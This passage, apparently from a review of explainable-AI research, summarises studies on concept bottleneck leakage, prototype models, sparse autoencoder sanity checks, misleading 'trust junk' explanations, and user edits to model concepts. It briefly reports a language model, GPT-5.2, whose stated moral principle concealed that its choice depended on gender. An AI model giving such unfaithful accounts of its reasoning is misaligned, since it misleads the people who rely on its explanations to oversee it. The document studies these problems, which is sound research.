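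Geirhos and colleagues also proved a general limit on how well a user can predict a unit's activation from the pictures that give its lowest and highest activations. If the user knows that these activations are 0 and 10, they can guess 5 for any new picture and be wrong by at most 5. For neural networks in general, no other way of using the two pictures can guarantee a smaller error, because many different functions share the same lowest and highest points.

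This result concerns what can be guaranteed, and real units may be more predictable than the worst case. Geirhos and colleagues consider the pictures useful for exploration, but recommend combining them with real examples and not treating them as confirmation. They also warn that someone with access to a network can manipulate what such explanations show, which matters to outside auditors.

A user can't tell that a label is wrong by looking only at the top examples from a single collection. If the tool also showed examples from a second collection and some that activate the concept only moderately, a careful user might notice that the label doesn't fit.

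### Named concepts that carry something else

Concept bottleneck models can also have this problem, even though people name the concepts before training and the model computes the label only from their values. A concept's value can carry information that its name doesn't suggest, which is called leakage. In an invented example, a model has to tell crows from ravens, which are equally common in the data, and its only concept is "black wings". Both birds have black wings, so the correct value is always 1, and a model given only that value would be right half the time.

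However, if researchers train both parts of the model together, it could learn to give crows a value of 0.95 and ravens 0.75 by looking at their bills, because this improves the label:

| | Picture of a crow | Picture of a raven |
|---|---|---|
| Correct value of "black wings" | 1 | 1 |
| Model's value | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| What the display shows (yes if above 0.5) | Black wings: yes | Black wings: yes |
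| Label ("crow" if above 0.85) | Crow (right) | Raven (right) |
| Label after a user sets the value to 1 | Crow (right) | Crow (wrong) |

The explanation is false even though every concept and label is correct, because the model distinguishes the birds by their bills and the display mentions only wings. The last row shows one way to discover this. The user correctly tells the model that the raven's wings are black, and the model changes a right answer to a wrong one. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that corrections can lower a leaky model's accuracy in this way.

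That paper measures leakage as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds the best accuracy achievable from the correct concept values. Here it is 100% − 50%, or 50 percentage points. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* uses information theory instead. In the example, the correct value of "black wings" never varies, so it contains 0 bits of information about the species. The model's value contains 1 bit, which is enough to tell two equally common species apart.

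Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) reviews the earlier evidence in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*. In 2021, Margeloiu and colleagues used heat maps to show that a model can predict a concept accurately even when it uses features that aren't specific to that concept. In 2022, Havasi and colleagues warned that correcting a concept value that carries hidden information may have unpredictable effects, because the user may change that information along with the concept.

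Rounding each value to 0 or 1 before the model computes the label would stop the leak, but in the example it would also reduce the accuracy to 50%. Espinosa Zarlenga objects to rounding because real lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, and without leakage the model cannot use anything the list leaves out. He argues for what he calls benign leakage, in which the model keeps the extra information separate from the named concepts. The crow and raven model would store the information about the bill in an additional, unnamed value, so a user could set "black wings" to 1 without affecting the information about the bill.

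To encourage this, he adds a penalty during training for wrong labels that remain after all the concepts have been set to their correct values. He tested the idea on photographs of birds with only 22 named concepts. One model had 500 additional unnamed values. The other had been trained in a way that leaves very little leakage:

| | Little leakage | 500 unnamed values |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the label | 47.6% | 73.3% |
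| Quality of concept predictions (100 is perfect, 50 is guessing) | 93.9 | 93.7 |

Corrections also helped the second model more. For each species, an average of 4.3 of the second model's five most heavily weighted values were among the first model's five most important concepts. Two versions of the first model, trained from different random starting points, had an overlap of 4.5. Espinosa Zarlenga asks why anyone should call one model interpretable and the other not.

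Espinosa Zarlenga's results refute the claim that leakage always makes corrections useless, though he acknowledges that some leaky models hardly respond to them. But the results don't help a user who wants to know whether the model's reasons are good. The unnamed values raise accuracy by almost 26 percentage points, so a large share of the predictions must depend on them, and any of them could represent water or a branch in the background. Even if each has a small weight, 500 of them together can outweigh five values with large weights. Espinosa Zarlenga rightly regards shortcuts as a legitimate concern that applies to neural networks in general, but the list of concepts was meant to let people see such shortcuts.

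Leakage can also do more damage on unfamiliar kinds of input. Espinosa Zarlenga et al. (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, found that on such input, leakage kept leading concept-based models from improving properly when users corrected the models' concepts. Their own model learns to use the leaked information only when the input resembles the training data.

A user cannot see leakage in an ordinary list of concepts. Even if the display shows the values 0.95 and 0.75, they look like different degrees of confidence about the wings.

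### Showing what a concept stands for

Another response to the problem is to make the meaning of each concept visible. Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, built a bottleneck model in which every concept prediction comes from a match with a stored picture. It works in four steps:

1. A segmentation program cuts the picture into parts, such as the hair in a photograph of a face.
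2. The model compares each part with a fixed set of learned prototypes and selects the most similar one.
3. The part receives the concepts that belong to that prototype, such as "blond hair" and "wavy hair".
4. The model computes the label from these concepts, each of which is either present or absent.

The all-or-nothing values in the last step prevent the kind of leakage in the crow and raven example. Halfway through training, the software replaces each prototype with the closest part of a real picture, so people see a realistic image. The user can view a table of every prototype and its concepts. If only two prototypes have the concept "red", then for this model "red" means "looks like the first picture or looks like the second". If a prototype for "grey hair" showed a pair of glasses, the user could spot the mistake.

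The new model was almost as accurate as an ordinary bottleneck model. It got 63.4% of the labels right on birds, compared with 63.6% for the ordinary model, and 83.0% on photographs of celebrities, compared with 84.0%. In another test, Colamonaco and colleagues deliberately included wrong concept labels in the training data for coloured digits. Some prototypes then had the wrong concepts, such as a picture of one digit with the name of another. Removing these prototypes raised concept accuracy from 92.9% to 96.9%.

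This is an improvement because users can notice from the display that a concept has the wrong meaning, but the main experiments did not ask anyone to try. Showing more prototypes improves accuracy but also gives the user more to check. For the bird images, each prototype was a whole photograph. If a prototype for "white belly" shows a gull above the sea, the user still can't tell whether the model matches the belly or the water.

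### Matches that people do not see

Everything in such a model depends on what the network treats as similar. Prototype models compare lists of activations, and two patches can be close together in those numbers but look quite different. Suppose a network describes a patch by just two features, its redness and a faint texture that people overlook:

| | Redness | Texture | Squared distance from the prototype |
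|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype: red wing | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Blue wing | 0 | 5 | (0 − 1)² + (5 − 5)² = 1 |
| Another red wing | 1 | 2 | (1 − 1)² + (2 − 5)² = 9 |

The network scores the blue wing as a much better match for the prototype, while a person would choose the red one. A network could plausibly rely on such textures, since networks can learn to use traces of JPEG compression that nobody sees. Colamonaco and colleagues point out that earlier prototype models learn without concept labels, so their prototypes may capture recurring visual patterns that do not correspond to human concepts. ProtoTree's similarity scores barely correlated with people's ratings, as one would expect if this happens often.

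Prototype-grounded models reduce the problem but do not remove it. Training pushes each prototype to resemble, pixel by pixel, the picture part it represents, and the prototype cannot store information that is missing from its image. However, a person can still miss information that is in the image.

The matching step can also make a poor match look good. The model turns similarities into probabilities with the formula

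*q*ⱼ = exp(*s*ⱼ) / (exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + … + exp(*s*ₘ))

where *s*ⱼ is the similarity of the part to prototype *j*, and *m* is the number of prototypes. With three prototypes and similarities of 5, 3 and 3, the first gets a probability of 79%. With similarities of −3, −5 and −5, it also gets 79%, although the part resembles none of them. Only the differences count, so a user who sees "79%" cannot tell a good match from the least bad one.

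Users are more likely to notice this mismatch than the others here, because the two patches are side by side on the screen. If the patches look nothing alike, something is wrong with the explanation or the model. But even if they look alike, the network may have matched them for another reason.

### Features that look meaningful by chance

Sparse autoencoders find features without using named concepts or prototypes. Researchers often judge these autoencoders by how well they reproduce a layer's activations and how easy their features are to interpret. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether an autoencoder that scores well on such measures has found the features the network uses.

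The first test used artificial activations made from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. Some features were common and others very rare, as in real networks. Four types of autoencoder each accounted for 71% of the variance in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the best recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. An autoencoder may therefore miss a shortcut that affects few pictures, such as a copyright tag.

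They then studied real language models, where nobody knows the true features. For comparison, they trained autoencoders with some of the weights restricted to random values. In one version, each feature's direction had to stay close to a random starting direction. They measured interpretability by how well a language model could predict, from a description of a feature, which texts would activate it. In the main comparison, the restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 and the fully trained ones 0.90. In a test of whether changing features could edit one fact without disturbing others, the restricted autoencoders scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72.

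Calling the directions "random" slightly overstates this result. In that version, each direction could move up to about 37 degrees from its starting direction, a cosine similarity of 0.8. A direction within this limit can still have a similarity of 0.6 with a true feature at right angles to the starting direction, which leaves considerable room for learning. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, one type of autoencoder accounted for 58% of the variance, compared with 85% after full training. Scores in the editing test also fell, to between 0.57 and 0.62 for another type. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of the measures, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

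In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of language models with random numbers, much as in the model test for heat maps, and trained autoencoders on the resulting activations. In many cases, the features were about as easy to interpret as those from the trained models, although the difference was larger for small models.

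A random network has learned nothing, but its features can still be interpretable, possibly because the text already has a structure that survives random processing. A feature that responds to one word is easy to describe, and features in the random networks tended to respond to only one or a few words. In the trained networks, features in later layers were less tied to single words. So the trained networks did contain something more, but the interpretability scores did not reflect it.

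The features can also change from one training run to the next. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compared autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Only some features appeared in more than one run, and larger autoencoders had a smaller share in common. The features found in only one run were often easy to interpret, so a single run may miss features that a user would have found meaningful.

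Features may also fail to carry over to other data. Lee and colleagues describe a case in which researchers studying a language model's chats found a feature for refusing requests, but it did not generalise when the same model processed ordinary web text.

Most of this evidence comes from language models, and it is unclear how far it applies to image networks. For those, Chiaburu and colleagues found that the standard measures of an autoencoder's quality did not correlate with one another or with their interpretability score. A user looking at one autoencoder's features cannot tell which would reappear in a second training run, or whether a network with random weights would have produced features that look just as convincing.

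## How explanations can raise trust without giving evidence

An explanation can mislead people even if every fact in it is true. It may leave out what matters and still make them more willing to rely on the model, perhaps because it looks thorough. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) tested this in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, using a model that nobody should have trusted.

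### True facts about an unfair model

The researchers used the records of about 20,000 people who took the bar exam between 1991 and 1997. Their model predicted that Black men would fail and everyone else would pass. It was right 93.7% of the time, but predicting a pass for everyone would have been right 94.8% of the time. The two rules differ only in what they predict for Black men, so the model's lower accuracy means that most of the Black men in the data passed.

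Participants recruited online each looked at eight candidates and judged whether they would pass. The researchers assigned them at random to three groups:

- 28 people saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and some background, such as the name of the prestigious university where computer scientists had developed the model.
- 27 people also saw statistics about the model's accuracy.
- 28 people saw all of this, along with charts of the candidate's scores and short profiles of three similar candidates.

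All the information was accurate, but none of it showed which facts the model used. The charts covered every feature in the data, which suggested that the model took them all into account. The similar candidates appeared with their real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which helped hide that the model predicted every Black man would fail.

People with the fullest display agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. They also had a higher rate of over-reliance, which means following the model when it was wrong (89.3% against 75.3%). Their average trust score was 25.3, compared with 16.8 for those who saw the least. The group with the accuracy statistics scored 20.1, which did not differ significantly from either.

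The people who saw the least rated the model's racial fairness at 3.9 on average on a seven-point scale, while both other groups averaged 4.8. Ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ significantly between the groups. In their written answers, 12 of the 28 people who saw the least mentioned problems with race or gender, more than in either of the other groups. Only three of the 83 participants, one in each group, partly understood what the model used, and nobody fully identified the rule.

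The groups were small, so the exact figures are uncertain. More importantly, no group saw information that would have exposed the rule. Correll and colleagues deliberately left out measures such as the importance of each feature, which would have pointed to race and gender. Many people might have rejected the model if they had seen them. The study therefore shows how irrelevant information affects people's judgement, but not how they would respond to a good explanation. It also can't separate the effect of how much information people saw from the effect of which information they saw, since the real exam results of similar candidates may have reassured them more than the extra charts did.

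Tools built with honest aims can also contain material that raises trust without giving evidence. ConceptExplainer's map of categories and its accuracy histogram help users find things, but they are not evidence that the network has good reasons for its predictions.

### Explanations with no content

An explanation that contains no information may sometimes be enough to raise trust. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) took this idea from an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library's copying machine. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed without being given a reason, and 94% agreed when the researcher said they were in a rush. When the researcher said they had to make copies, a reason that added nothing to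 the request, 93% agreed.

Eiband and colleagues tried something similar with a mock-up of an app that recommends meals. Thirty people with a background in IT planned meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations. The second saw empty ones, such as a statement that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The third saw explanations with some content, such as a statement that the app used her age, weight and height to work out how many calories she needed.

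| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Felt they understood how it processed the data | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The difference in trust is striking, but the salad result could easily be a coincidence. If four of the 20 people in the first two groups would have chosen the salad anyway, random assignment would put all four in the same group about 9% of the time. One of the supposedly empty explanations also promised the best result from the recommended meal. The four people in the empty-explanation group who chose the salad said they wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have responded to that promise.

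Other experiments have found no such effect, or the opposite one. In *My, my, how can I resist you?* (2023), Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether Eurovision songs were winners or losers. Some received an AI's prediction with a plausible but unfaithful explanation. Fewer of these participants followed the AI than in the group without explanations, and participants tended to trust their own intuition. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) reports that explanations did not raise people's stated trust in any condition. They lowered trust in the most accurate classifier and made no difference to trust in a very bad one.

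Length may also affect trust. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) studied programs that choose their actions based on explicit beliefs and goals. Full explanations lowered trust compared with no explanation, perhaps because they were too long or complex. Explanations of why the program chose one action instead of another led to more trust than full explanations did.

One possible reason the results conflict is that people can judge some tasks better than others. Most people have an opinion about a song, and anyone can see that a classifier is bad if it is nearly always wrong. But few people can tell from a profile whether someone will pass the bar exam, so they have less basis for doubting a display that looks authoritative.

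Odd-looking explanations can also make people trust an image classifier too little. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people significantly underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them, however accurate it had been. Users may therefore underrate a model that relies on useful features they don't recognise.

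### When people can see the whole model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether showing people the entire model solves the problem. Its four experiments had a total of 3,800 participants, none chosen for their expertise. They estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that multiplied each feature by a fixed amount and added up the results. Some saw this formula, with either two features or eight, while others saw only the model's predictions. Everyone saw essentially the same prediction for a given apartment. The formula was the whole model, so the explanation could not be unfaithful or leave out anything relevant.

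People who saw a two-feature model and its formula were the best at predicting the model's output. However, they didn't follow its predictions on ordinary apartments any more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model without a formula. Following the predictions more closely could have improved their own estimates, which were less accurate than the model's.

The more important test was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the prediction was far too high. People who saw the formula could in principle have worked out why, yet they corrected the prediction less than people who could not see the formula. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the two groups' estimates did not differ significantly in how far they were from the prediction.

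A second experiment, with 750 new participants and lower apartment prices, gave much the same results. In the third, people estimated the price of every apartment before they learned about the model. Those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than similar participants had in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some people saw a note saying that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared for them.

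Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people overlooked the strange combination of rooms because the formula gave them so much to look at. Excessive trust seems less likely, because people who saw the formula did not generally follow the model more closely. In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula were slightly more confident in the model than those who saw eight features and no formula, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale. The second experiment did not confirm this difference.

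A person studying ten groups of image patches could be distracted in the same way. It might help to decide which features would be good reasons before looking at the concepts, as it helped to estimate the price first. These experiments did not test this approach with concepts.

### Why expertise is not a cure

Data scientists make some of the same mistakes. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 of them at a large technology company examine a model that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Each used one of two popular tools. One displays a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature, and the other, SHAP, divides the credit for a prediction among the features.

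Participants found an average of 2.5 of the six problems the researchers had prepared, yet they rated their confidence in understanding the displays at 5.6 out of 7. In one of the problems, the researchers had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, so the predictions jumped at that age. Only four of the 11 participants expressed suspicion. One noticed the jump, could not explain it, and concluded that it "makes sense" because the tool clearly showed it. Several trusted the tools because they were publicly available and widely used.

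Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw displays with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These people were less confident that the model was reasonable, but no less willing to deploy it. Across both versions, about two thirds of participants favoured deployment. The decision was hypothetical, so a wrong answer had no consequences for them. More experienced data scientists were less likely to favour deployment when the feature names were rearranged, which suggests that expertise helps somewhat.

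*From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists who used SHAP to examine a model of who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. The novices tended to treat the charts as the truth. One recalled a chart as showing that men were more likely to survive, the reverse of what happened, and thought that an individual prediction agreed with it. The experts were more sceptical and often did their own analysis instead, but several blamed SHAP for faults in the data or the model, a mistake that can make people dismiss a useful tool.

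The novices answered 80.9% of the questions about the model correctly and the experts 74.2%. With such small groups and widely varying scores, this difference may be due to chance. Naqvi and colleagues attribute it to the novices studying every chart closely while the experts skimmed. Both groups knew more about machine learning than the non-experts that tools such as ConceptExplainer are meant for.

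### Explanations in words

Language models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences, which makes the explanations easier to read but no easier to check. In the position paper *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that such explanations are highly plausible but may well be unfaithful. They cite studies in which people found the explanations persuasive even when the model's answer was wrong.

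*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) measured this effect with 125 high school graduates. The participants judged whether the language model DeepSeek R1 had correctly answered problems from a very difficult entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. They knew some mathematics, physics and chemistry, but the researchers expected most of the problems to be too hard for them. Each person saw eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment.

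There were five groups of 25. One saw only the answers. Two others also saw the model's reasoning trace, the text it generates before answering, or a summary of it. For the remaining two groups, a different language model wrote the explanations. It gave either reasons why the answer was right, or reasons why it might be right and reasons why it might be wrong. One can calculate *d*′, the measure of how well people tell two kinds of case apart, from the published rates:

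| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| Reasons for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Reasons for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |

People who saw reasons for an answer were more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. People who saw reasons for and against it accepted right answers more often and wrong answers less often, by about 7 percentage points in each case. In this second group, 40.9% of accepted answers were wrong, the lowest share of any group. Palod and colleagues call this share false trust.

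The researchers conclude that showing both sides was the only condition that really helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but their figures don't support this. Summaries also raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, and full traces scored slightly higher on *d*′ than showing both sides did. False trust was highest, at 47.3%, in the group with no explanations. The researchers think these people knew too little to judge an answer without an explanation.

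The differences are also small. People who saw reasons for and against gave the correct verdict 60.4% of the time, compared with 53.8% for those who saw only the answer. With about 200 verdicts in each group, chance could easily produce a gap this size. Showing reasons for and against is promising but needs a larger test.

Participants said that the reasons for an answer helped them understand how the AI had reached it in 83.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the reasoning traces. Yet a different model had written those reasons afterwards, with instructions to argue that the answer was correct. Participants accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found a reasoning trace helpful, but only 35.6% when they found it unhelpful. They were right less often when they found the trace helpful (55.8%) than when they found it unhelpful (66.7%).

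Arguments against an answer can give a reader as little evidence as arguments for it. In one published example, the answer was correct, and the arguments against it only listed mistakes that someone might make in the calculation. A reader who could not do the calculation could not tell whether any of those mistakes had occurred.

Herrewijnen and colleagues likewise recommend treating a model's explanations as arguments for people to weigh, but add that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. Arguments about an answer also don't settle whether the model had a good reason for it. A user checking a husky classifier would need evidence for and against the claim that it relies on snow.

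### Whether a model's own explanation predicts its behaviour

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They tested whether a language model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict the model's answer to a similar question. For example, a model might judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. The observer then predicts the model's verdict on a patient who differs in one or two respects, such as age.

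The study covered 18 language models released in 2025 and 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics. Five language models, some of them also among the 18, acted as observers and made each prediction with and without the explanation. The researchers measured the benefit as a share of the largest possible improvement:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

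The gain is the fraction by which explanations reduce an observer's errors, so raising accuracy from 70% to 79% is a gain of 9/30, or 30%. The models' explanations produced gains of 11% to 37%, or about 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy. Averaged over the models, the gain was highest for questions about diabetes (42.8%) and lowest for moral dilemmas (6.0%).

To test whether the models drew on knowledge of themselves, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family, and by 1.7 to 3.0 percentage points for the other four families. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of how they reach their answers. But roughly nine tenths of the benefit remained when the explanation came from a model with no access to the first one's computation.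 Explanations may therefore help observers mostly by offering a sensible account of why anyone would give that answer.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading: all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading them. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, again killing the men.

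The first explanation gave no hint that gender mattered, and only the second question revealed that it did. A good average is therefore little help to someone reading a single explanation. The observers were also all language models, so it is uncertain whether people would benefit as much.

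## Letting users edit a model's concepts

The observers in the study by Mayne and colleagues had to predict how a model's answer would change. With a concept bottleneck model, a user can instead change a concept's value and see the new label. This affects only one prediction. Other methods change the model permanently, for instance by removing a concept and retraining.

### One corrected concept, step by step

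Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, used a model that distinguishes two similar birds, Le Conte's sparrow and the Savannah sparrow, by six concepts. The first part of the model gives each concept a value *c* between −1 (absent) and 1 (present). The second part multiplies each value by a fixed weight *w* and adds up the results:

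score = *w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *w*₆*c*₆

probability of Savannah sparrow = 1 / (1 + exp(−score))

A positive score therefore means "Savannah" and a negative one "Le Conte's". Suppose the model looks at a photograph of a Savannah sparrow and misses its striped chest. The concepts here are those of the study, but the numbers are invented:

| Concept | Weight | Model's value | Contribution to the score | Contribution after the correction |
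|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-coloured eyebrow | −1 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Warm-coloured chest | −1 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Plain sides | −1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Crested head | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| White throat | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Striped chest | 2 | −0.9 | −1.8 | 2.0 |
| Score | | | −0.3 | 3.5 |
| Probability of Savannah | | | 43% | 97% |
| Label | | | Le Conte's (wrong) | Savannah (right) |

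The screen shows each concept as a box, blue if the model detected it and grey if not. The user clicks the grey "striped chest" box, the software sets that concept's value to 1, and the predicted label changes.

The user has learned that the label for this picture depends on the striped chest, given the other five values. This is a fact about the model's computation, whereas a LIME explanation is an approximation. But the boxes don't show how strongly the model detected each concept, and a click sets a concept to its full value of 1 or −1. A click can therefore make a concept seem more important than it was. For example, switching off "crested head" would lower the score by 1.4, although the crest had contributed only 0.4.

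The intervention does not show why the model missed the stripes or what made it detect a white throat. The click overwrites the output of the first part of the model, which infers concepts from the picture. If that part had learned to infer "striped chest" from the grass around the bird, the box would be correct in most familiar pictures, and the user would find nothing to correct.

In the real sparrow model, this step hid what some of the concept detectors had been trained to find. Bogani and colleagues trained them on the labels of a standard bird dataset, then reworded some labels on the screen to make them easier to interpret. "Brown crown" became "crested head", although a crest is a tuft of feathers, not a colour. A label for the colour of the nape became "warm-coloured eyebrow". The crown detector was also inaccurate. In 59 test pictures, it found 30% of the birds labelled as having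 a brown crown, and only half of the birds it picked out had that label, about the same as in a random selection. A user might notice that the "crested head" box was often wrong, but couldn't learn from clicking it that the detector had been trained on labels for brown crowns.

### Emails, sparrows and four levels of support

Bogani and colleagues tested the sparrow model and a similar one that classifies emails as legitimate or fraudulent. Their results cover 705 people in the UK, 363 for the email model and 342 for the sparrow model. About 63% of them said they had no clear understanding of how AI systems work, and fewer than 3% developed such systems.

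Each person classified ten items without learning whether the answers were correct. The researchers selected the items so that the model was right about eight and wrong about two. They assigned people to four groups, which differed in what they saw:

| Support | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| The model's label | 81% | 79% |
| The label and the six concepts | 83% | 82% |
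| The label and six concepts that people could change | 83% | 83% |

For the emails, all three kinds of support improved accuracy significantly, with no significant differences among them. For the sparrows, both groups that saw concepts did significantly better than the group without support, while the group that saw only the label did not. This is weak evidence that the concepts themselves helped, because these groups did not do significantly better than the label-only group. The model alone would have scored 80%.

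A check is most useful when the model is wrong. On emails the model misclassified, people who saw only the label were right 55% of the time, and people who also saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, a significant difference. People who could edit the concepts did not do significantly better than those who saw only the label.

The sparrow results were less encouraging. When the model was wrong, people with editable concepts were right 60% of the time. Estimates from the published averages put the other groups at about 69% without support, 55% with the label and 50% with fixed concepts. None of these differences was significant, but they suggest that a wrong label can mislead people even when they can see the concepts behind it. The benefit for sparrows came from following the model when it was right, in which case accuracy rose from 74% without support to 85% with the label and about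 90% with concepts.

People noticed some of the model's mistakes about concepts. In the sparrow study, those who could edit changed 33% of the wrongly detected concepts and 5% of the correct ones. For emails, the figures were 22% and 9%. If every change is counted as a judgement that the concept was wrong, *d*′ is 1.20 for sparrows and 0.57 for emails. The difference makes sense, because a stripe is easier to verify than an "operational tone". When two of the researchers labelled the concepts, they initially agreed on 90% of the labels for the birds but only 74% for the emails. Some of the changes were probably experiments, though, since the instructions invited people to see whether the model's label would change.

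### People who never edited

About a third of the people who could edit the model's concepts never did (31 of 87 in the email study and 30 of 86 in the sparrow study), which lowers the average editing rates. In the sparrow study, people who edited at least once changed about half of the wrong concepts and 8% of the correct ones.

When Bogani and colleagues excluded the people who never edited, the sparrow group's accuracy rose from 83% to 86%, significantly better than the 79% for people who saw only the label (*p* = 0.049). The paper's claim that editable concepts are better than a plain label depends largely on this comparison.

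The comparison has a self-selection problem. The researchers assigned people to the editing group at random, but those people chose whether to edit. The ones who did may have been more motivated or better at seeing the features, while the label-only group still included its unmotivated members.

Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that it explains the whole result, since leaving out the same kind of people did not improve the email results as much. This argument is not very strong, because extra effort may help more with birds that have visible markings than with vaguely worded email concepts. A better argument is that the sparrow editors were more accurate on the birds they edited than on the ones they left alone. But they chose which birds to edit, and may have chosen those whose features they could see best. Requiring a random half of the group to check every concept would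 be a fairer test.

The sparrow study also lost participants unevenly across groups. The researchers excluded 209 of 551 people, mostly for failing attention checks. Of the 196 who failed a check, 130 were in the group without support and nine were in the editing group. Those who remained in the group without support may have been unusually attentive, which would make the benefit of support look smaller than it was.

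Editing did not make people trust the model more overall. In both studies, people who had edited were less inclined than the label-only group to agree that the system could outperform a novice. Seeing the model's mistakes may have lowered their opinion of it.

### Skin specialists and blackjack players

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports two earlier, smaller studies. In the first, 12 doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology each judged ten pictures that showed either melanoma or a harmless growth. The model used 22 clinical concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and classified 70% of the pictures correctly. Participants could change each concept with a slider, and half of them also saw heat maps.

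Seven of the 12 specialists used the sliders. They made 93 changes on about 32 of the 120 pictures, and two of them made almost 60 of these changes. Only 14 changes altered the model's label. The specialists who intervened were right 78.6% of the time, nearly the same as the 78.0% for those who didn't.

In the second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with a model that read the cards and recommended a move. Half had a model that was 98.9% accurate in tests, and half had one that was 81.3% accurate. Of the 52 players who could edit concepts, such as the total value of their cards, 23 did so.

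Furby and colleagues took agreement with the model as a sign of trust. Players agreed with the model on 77.1% of the moves where they changed nothing. Where they made changes, they agreed with its original recommendation 76.7% of the time, with its final one 83.3% of the time, and with at least one of the two 86.7% of the time.

This increase may not mean that the model persuaded anyone. A player can keep moving the sliders until the model recommends the move they already wanted, and the study counts this as agreement. Counting two recommendations also gives the player two chances to agree.

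The specialists' results are similarly ambiguous. They agreed with the model's original label on 81.8% of the pictures they left alone but only 65.6% of those they edited. Furby and colleagues conclude that editing helped specialists avoid trusting the model too much. But specialists may have edited pictures because they already disagreed with the label.

Greater agreement did not reliably improve accuracy. Players who saw concepts chose the best move more often than players without explanations, but being able to edit the concepts made no significant difference. Among players who had sliders but no heat maps, those who edited were more accurate than those who didn't with the weaker model (84.3% against 75.7%) and less accurate with the better one (83.8% against 86.6%). These comparisons are very uncertain because each divides a group of 13 people by whether they chose to edit.

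Koh and colleagues showed in simulations that replacing wrong concept values with correct ones makes the model's labels more accurate. When people did the editing, the concepts mostly became more accurate, but the labels usually did not. Furby and colleagues suspect this is because the models weigh concepts differently from people. Another reason may be that people were often exploring. The researchers classified 45 of the specialists' 93 changes as something other than simple corrections.

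### A good decision and a correct verdict

Bogani et al. and Furby et al. both measured the joint accuracy of person and model, which can improve even when the person has misjudged the model. Neither group asked participants whether the model had good reasons or whether they would reject it.

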